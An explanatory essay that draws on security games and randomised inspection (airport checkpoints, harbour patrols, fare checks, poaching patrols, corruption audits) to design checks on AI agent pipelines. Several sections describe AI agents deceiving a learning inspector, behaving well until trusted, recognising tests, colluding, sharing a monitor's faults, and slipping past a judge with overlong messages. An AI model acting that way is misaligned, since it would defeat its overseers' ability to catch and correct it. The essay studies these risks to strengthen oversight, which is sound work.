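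A large collection of known attacks may also contain little variety. He et al. compared two automated methods for generating attacks to train an agent against. One method's attacks succeeded 69% of the time during this process and the other's 33%. Yet the strongest unseen attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on the more successful attacks, compared with 27.5% against the other agent. The researchers found that both methods kept returning to similar strategies, so extra successes added little new information. By analogy, an inspector may learn no more from 500 alerts about one trick than from five.

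### Misleading an inspector that learns

An attacker who expects future rounds can act deceptively at first to shape the policy it will face later. Suppose the company in the example above starts with equal coverage and tries to infer what the attacker wants. If the attacker plays its true best response, it reveals its interest in customer data, and the company steers it accordingly, leaving it an expected gain of 3.97 per round. If the attacker pretends to care most about the code, the company settles on 61% coverage for the coder and 35% for the analyst. The attacker then goes through the analyst and raises its expected gain to 6.45.

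The company loses 3.87 per round, exactly what it would have lost by equalising its own losses and learning nothing. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that manipulation normally leaves the defender with the coverage that offers the best guarantee against any attacker, which it could have calculated at the start.

While coverage is equal at 25%, pretending by striking the coder earns this attacker 4.5 per round instead of 7.5. Ten rounds of pretence lose it 30, which takes about 12 later rounds to recover. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this trade-off to protect the defender. Their algorithms react slowly to each observation, so an attacker who values present gains more than distant ones has little reason to give up payoff now. A model with many copies and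 no deadline might be more patient than such an attacker. In Gan and colleagues' approach, the defender commits in advance to a rule for using what it learns, and chooses that rule assuming attackers may lie.

The simplest deception is for an agent to behave well until the company trusts it and checks it less. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a principal (here, the company) that prevents this by hiding from the agent whether a task is real or a test. Suppose the agent cares only about one successful attack, must pass every test before real use, and cannot tell tests from real use. It must then attack with the same probability in both. With one test, its best choice is to attack half the time, so it fails the test in 50% of cases and succeeds in real use in 25%. With nine tests, its best choice is to attack only 10% of the time, so it fails a test in 61% of cases and succeeds in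 4%. More tests therefore expose more bad agents and make them attack less often, which agrees with the abstract of a University of Oxford talk on the model. The benefit disappears if the agent can recognise a test.

### Attackers who work together

The two-player game treats the attacker as one party with one aim. If the coder and the analyst are both compromised and each sends a bad message in the same run, an inspector with one check can stop only one of them. If the attackers need only one success, they always win unless the company holds all final writes until the check is finished and stops the whole run after a catch. With those safeguards, the chance of a catch depends on how the inspector draws its checks. When the two agents have coverage of 61% and 35%, assigning a single check to at most one of them per run catches one in 97% of runs, while deciding separately whether to check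 each agent catches at least one in 75%.

Experiments on cooperation between models mostly concern prices, not sabotage. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce the collusion, but urgency could sustain it. *Position* (2026) added a model that acted as a warden and fined sellers in a pricing game. The fines generally had little effect on collusion, and sometimes none. They amounted to a few percent of total profit, so the deterrence formula would also predict little effect.

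According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), authorities in electricity markets and public procurement screen large numbers of bids for patterns that suggest coordination, then investigate the cases that stand out. An inspector of AI agents could likewise compare the coder's messages with the analyst's, since each set might look harmless alone.

### Checkers that share the attacker's faults

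The inspector may also be more than one party. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a monitor built from the same model as the coder shares the coder's aims and raises no alarms. The chance of catching the coder within 14 attempts then falls from 51% to 41%, and it stays below 80% however many attempts the coder makes.

Wang and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem. Reward models overscored answers from their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to answers from other families. Training did not widen this gap, so the trained models did not learn to exploit a related checker more than an unrelated one. A reward model's accuracy mattered far more than its family. The models were small and were not trying to collude, so the result covers only the effect of shared faults.

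People can also put pressure on agents. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), nine models reviewed a fictional client's accounts. None lowered its estimate significantly when the client asked, and only two, both with open weights, did so when a partner in the audit firm asked.

Agarwal and colleagues cite an older proposal to pay human enforcers enough that collusion is irrational. The random second reviews they suggest for their own auditor could serve the same purpose. A checker might gain B by staying silent about a bad message and lose M if exposed. By the coverage formula, it has no reason to stay silent once the chance of exposure exceeds B / (B + M). The second reviewer must not share the checker's aims, or it will have the same reason to stay silent.

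## What happened when randomised inspection was used in practice

Police forces, coast guards and government auditors have been inspecting people at random for about two decades. Much of the published evidence on the patrol systems comes from the researchers who built them or from CREATE, a University of Southern California research centre that helped pay for some of them, so it matters what the studies measured.

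### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR, the program that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, has the most detailed evaluation. The group that developed the program published the evaluation in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010).

Some of the evidence for ARMOR comes from its own game model, in which three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the terminals better than six on a uniformly random one. The schedules also changed little when the researchers quadrupled the harm from a successful attack. These calculations assume that the model describes attackers' goals correctly. To test the assumptions about behaviour, the researchers had volunteers play a game in which they tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's method beat uniform randomness in every condition, whether the volunteers knew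 the guards' strategy fully, partly or not at all.

The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, including 22 guns in one car. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. They had no figures for a comparable month before ARMOR, and a driver with a gun is not necessarily planning an attack.

A before-and-after comparison would also have been hard to interpret. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint, left it in place all day and rotated it through a fixed sequence. Afterwards they ran several and moved them during the day, partly because they had a bigger budget. Any change in arrests could have come from the extra checkpoints. The old sequence was so predictable that almost any random schedule would have been an improvement, so the comparison would have been little help in judging whether ARMOR's calculated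 odds worked better than plain randomness. The only evidence on that question comes from the model and the laboratory game.

Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off on different days, but thought this "at best impractical and at worst unethical". Even that experiment could not have counted attacks that people planned and then abandoned.

### Harbour patrols and air marshals

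The U.S. Coast Guard began using PROTECT in the port of Boston in April 2011. Unlike ARMOR, PROTECT assumes an attacker who makes mistakes, using the quantal response model with λ = 1.5. Its developers compared patrol logs from before and after the change. Crews had patrolled often on one day of the week and rarely on another, and had not consistently favoured the most valuable areas, but both patterns disappeared under PROTECT. The Coast Guard also reports that testing in Boston eliminated the old patterns and increased patrols around the most valuable infrastructure. These changes show that the crews carried out the plan, but they aren't evidence about attackers.

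A Coast Guard team that played terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. With no additional boats, crews also began reporting illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before. However, the crews had received new guidance on conducting patrols at about the same time, so the randomised schedule may not be the only cause of these changes.

*Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects* (Byrd, Maya and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% improvement in operations for PROTECT. That figure is an opinion rather than a measurement. A research employee and the former director of the centre that had funded PROTECT gave the estimate in a trial of a questionnaire.

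The Boston project also showed that people can mistake randomness for a fault. During a 60-day test, a user noticed that no patrol ever started at four in the morning or four in the afternoon, and asked whether the program was broken. If the program draws 60 start times at random, with all 24 hours equally likely, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two hours should be missing on average. A manager who sees that the coder has gone unchecked for a while may also want to correct the draw, but doing so would make it more predictable.

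The problem of deterrence arises most directly with IRIS, the air marshals' scheduler. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that deterring attacks was a key part of the marshals' mission. The GAO recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) look for ways to assess the marshals' deterrent effect. From 2018 to 2021, the TSA studied how adversaries change their plans in response to the security measures they perceive.

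In a 2016 audit, the GAO recommended that the marshals' service take more account of risk when dividing its staff between domestic and international flights. The published evaluation of IRIS concerns international flights. A scheduler can make the best use of the marshals assigned to those flights even if too many or too few have been assigned to them. The software company could have the same problem if it set the coder's share of the budget by habit and then optimised the checks on the coder's messages.

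### Did security games save $100 million?

Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. One of the two articles they cite, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), estimates a median net benefit of about $385 million, with a 90% range from $54 million to $877 million. That estimate covers ten research products for the Coast Guard, most of which are unrelated to patrols. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019), a presentation from CREATE, attributes two thirds of a nearly identical total to a model that forecasts coastal flooding, and a sixth, or $64 million, to ARMOR and PROTECT together.

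The other article, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), covers airport patrols and air marshals. Estimates for all three schedulers appear in von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*.

| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
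| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |

The claim therefore depends on IRIS, which provides almost nine tenths of the combined benefit. "Saving" is also misleading for much of that benefit. PROTECT's benefit is the estimated value of making ports less vulnerable at the same cost, and no agency's spending fell by that amount.

ARMOR's benefit consists mainly of lower costs. Maya assumes that the airport needed four teams before ARMOR and two afterwards, which saves about $3 million a year in pay. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. Over ten years, the benefit net of the program's cost is $30.7 million. It would have been $15.6 million if ARMOR had replaced only one team, and $0.4 million, all from seizures, if it had replaced none.

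The presentation's sensitivity chart varies overtime, years of use and the value of a seizure, but not the number of teams, although the result depends almost entirely on that number. Halving the teams is also hard to reconcile with the account by Taylor and colleagues, in which the airport's budget grew and the police ran more checkpoints than before. The two are compatible if the airport would otherwise have hired even more officers, but then the saving is relative to a plan that nobody carried out.

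The estimate for the air marshals instead depends on a "rationality assumption", which probably means that what an agency spends on protection reflects what the protection is worth. Under this assumption, the 2020 article puts a value on a relative increase in security without a measure of how secure flights were to begin with. In a 2018 assessment in the *Journal of Transportation Security*, Stewart finds that air marshals and behaviour detection officers, who together cost nearly $1.3 billion a year, are not cost-effective. If that is right, a value based on the marshals' budget is too high, although a better schedule for the same marshals could still improve security.

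Von Winterfeldt and colleagues say that only order-of-magnitude analysis is feasible for most research products, and that estimating the benefits is the most challenging task. The figures make it plausible that the schedulers, which were cheap to build, were worth their cost, but do not support a claim that the government measurably saved $100 million.

### Fares in Los Angeles and Munich

Fare evasion suits experiments much better than terrorism does, because it happens every day and inspectors record each case. The first attempt to schedule ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro failed because the program gave officers a fixed timetable. Late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting them, and an officer who missed one train could not follow the rest of the plan.

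In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) replaced the timetable with a Markov decision process, a plan that specifies what to do next from every place and time a patrol might be in, so that a delayed team can resume it. They tested it with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department over 21 days in 2013, alongside patrols working in the usual way for comparison. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later review by the developers, the game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more evaders and issued more warnings.

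The trial is stronger evidence than anything from the airport because it had a comparison group. But it measured interception rather than deterrence. Deterrence would eventually reduce the number of evaders caught, and passengers could hardly have learned a new inspection pattern within 21 days. The trial also compared complete patrol methods, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the calculated odds and how much from having a plan that officers could resume after an interruption.

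Munich's ticket inspections are a longer-term example. Avenhaus found that the checking rate roughly fitted his model, but the fines recovered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In the model, employing fewer inspectors would not close this gap, because the operator's average income per check depends on how many passengers dodge the fare, and at equilibrium it equals the cost of the check however many checks there are.

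The city treasurer was also wrong to judge the inspections by their profit. A single inspector on the whole network would probably make a profit, because so many people would travel without tickets. If inspectors checked everyone, nobody would dodge the fare and there would be no fines. The software company should be equally careful about judging its checks by the number of bad messages they find.

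Avenhaus points to the regular dodgers who recognised the inspectors, and says the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel. He suggests dividing passengers into groups and concentrating checks where dodging pays best. Honest mistakes, such as leaving a monthly pass at home, made no significant difference to the model's results. In a pipeline, the overall coverage could likewise be correct while an agent that recognises checks, or works at quiet hours, is much less likely to be caught.

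### Patrols against poachers

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, applies security games to ranger patrols. It predicts where poachers will set snares and suggests patrol routes. As on the Metro, the first routes did not suit the people following them. In Malaysia, they did not account for hills and valleys that rangers could not easily cross, so the developers redesigned the routes around ridges and other natural paths.

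*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) describes a controlled field test of the predictions in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. The researchers selected 27 areas of nine square kilometres each that rangers had seldom patrolled, and had rangers visit them over five months.

| Predicted risk | Areas | Distance patrolled | Signs of poaching found | Finds per 100 km |
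|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 130 km | 15 | 11.6 |
| Low | 22 | 322 km | 4 | 1.2 |

Rangers found about nine times as much per kilometre where the model had predicted a high risk. Although the numbers are small, this tests whether the predictions could direct a patrol to the right places, but not whether randomisation helps. Poachers who noticed the new patrols could move, which would make a map based on their old habits less accurate. Measuring this would require following the same areas for longer and comparing predictable patrols with random ones.

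### Audits of roads and town halls

Economists have come closer to measuring deterrence by comparing what people did under different audit policies. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was about 4%. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken measured the missing money as the gap between that estimate and the villages' reported spending.

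About 28% of spending was missing in villages without the announcement, and some eight percentage points less in those that expected an audit. Raising coverage from 4% to 100% therefore prevented less than a third of the loss. A possible explanation comes from the coverage formula, under which even an inspection that is certain to happen deters only if it is likely to expose the offence and lead to a penalty. These auditors mostly found faults in procedure and paperwork, which are a weak basis for prosecution. Officials in the audited villages also adapted by getting more of their relatives jobs on the project, a favour that was less likely to be penalised in an audit of the accounts.

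Brazil has chosen municipalities for audits by public lottery since 2003. Each lottery drew around 60 of the country's more than 5,500 municipalities, or about 1%, and auditors then examined how the local government had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities being audited for the first time with those that had been audited before. Because the lottery had chosen who was audited earlier, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Corruption was 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. This is a proportional fall, so it is much smaller than Indonesia's eight percentage points.

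An earlier audit also raised the chance of later legal action by about 20%, and Avis and colleagues attribute most of the fall in corruption to the legal consequences politicians expected, rather than to fear of losing an election. The comparison measures the effect of having already been audited, not the effect of the lottery itself, because every municipality in the study was subject to the lottery. In a game where everyone already knows the odds and the penalties, a past audit would not change behaviour, so the mayors had apparently learned something about the consequences from theirs.

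### From patrols to pipelines

Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether a schedule deters them. Stewart reports that attacks on aviation make up 0.5% of all terrorist attacks, and that airports account for less than half of those. If an airport could expect one attack every 50 years, it would have to go about 150 years without one to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the rate had fallen.

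A pipeline can produce such evidence much faster. The software company could copy its system, tell the coder to insert a back door when it thinks it can escape notice, and run the same tasks under different announced coverages. With 1,000 runs at each of two coverages, it would usually detect a fall in the attack rate from 40% to 34%. It could also save a run just before a check and continue it both with and without the check, which is impossible with a harbour patrol. The tests of AI pipelines described earlier have mostly measured how well checks repair the damage from agents that attack regardless of the checks, so this advantage is still largely unused.

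The results may not apply to attackers other than the one tested. A model told to cheat may respond to checks differently from one that cheats for its own reasons, and an attack that the company's engineers invent may be easier to catch than one they have not thought of. A model that recognises the copy as a test may also behave better there than in real work.

Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with the detection of credit card fraud and computer intrusions. In those fields, attacks are frequent, companies keep records of many known cases, people can often tell afterwards which alarms were right, and defenders can try several methods on the same live data. A company running a pipeline of AI agents can likewise compare two checking policies on the same messages. But it may lack good records of attacks, because a back door that nobody finds will be recorded as a harmless message.

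The audit results don't carry over directly to AI pipelines, mainly because the penalties differ. A Brazilian mayor is still the same person after an audit, so a court can end his career or imprison him. The closest counterpart in a pipeline is an employee who abuses legitimate access to the planner, and the evidence from Indonesia and Brazil fits that attacker best. An outsider who plants text on a web page has much less to lose.

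Planting instructions for AI agents also takes far less effort than attacking an airport. An airport attacker may need months of preparation, and each reconnaissance visit gives the police a chance to notice. Taylor and colleagues therefore count making attacks harder to plan as one way a security system can help. Planting text online involves hardly any of that preparation or risk. A patrol that stopped 90% of armed attackers would be a great success, but if checks stop 90% of 1,000 planted instructions, about 100 still succeed.

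Software follows a schedule more reliably than people, who can be called away to medical emergencies, but a judge model can fail to answer in time and a human reviewer can be ill. In PROTECT's simulations, actual coverage differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. The schedule that allowed for a fallible attacker coped with these errors better than the one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The latter left several targets equally exposed, so a shortfall at any of them was damaging. The company also has to decide what to do with a message that was never checked. If the pipeline lets it through, a compromised coder could avoid inspection by writing messages so long that the judge runs out of time.
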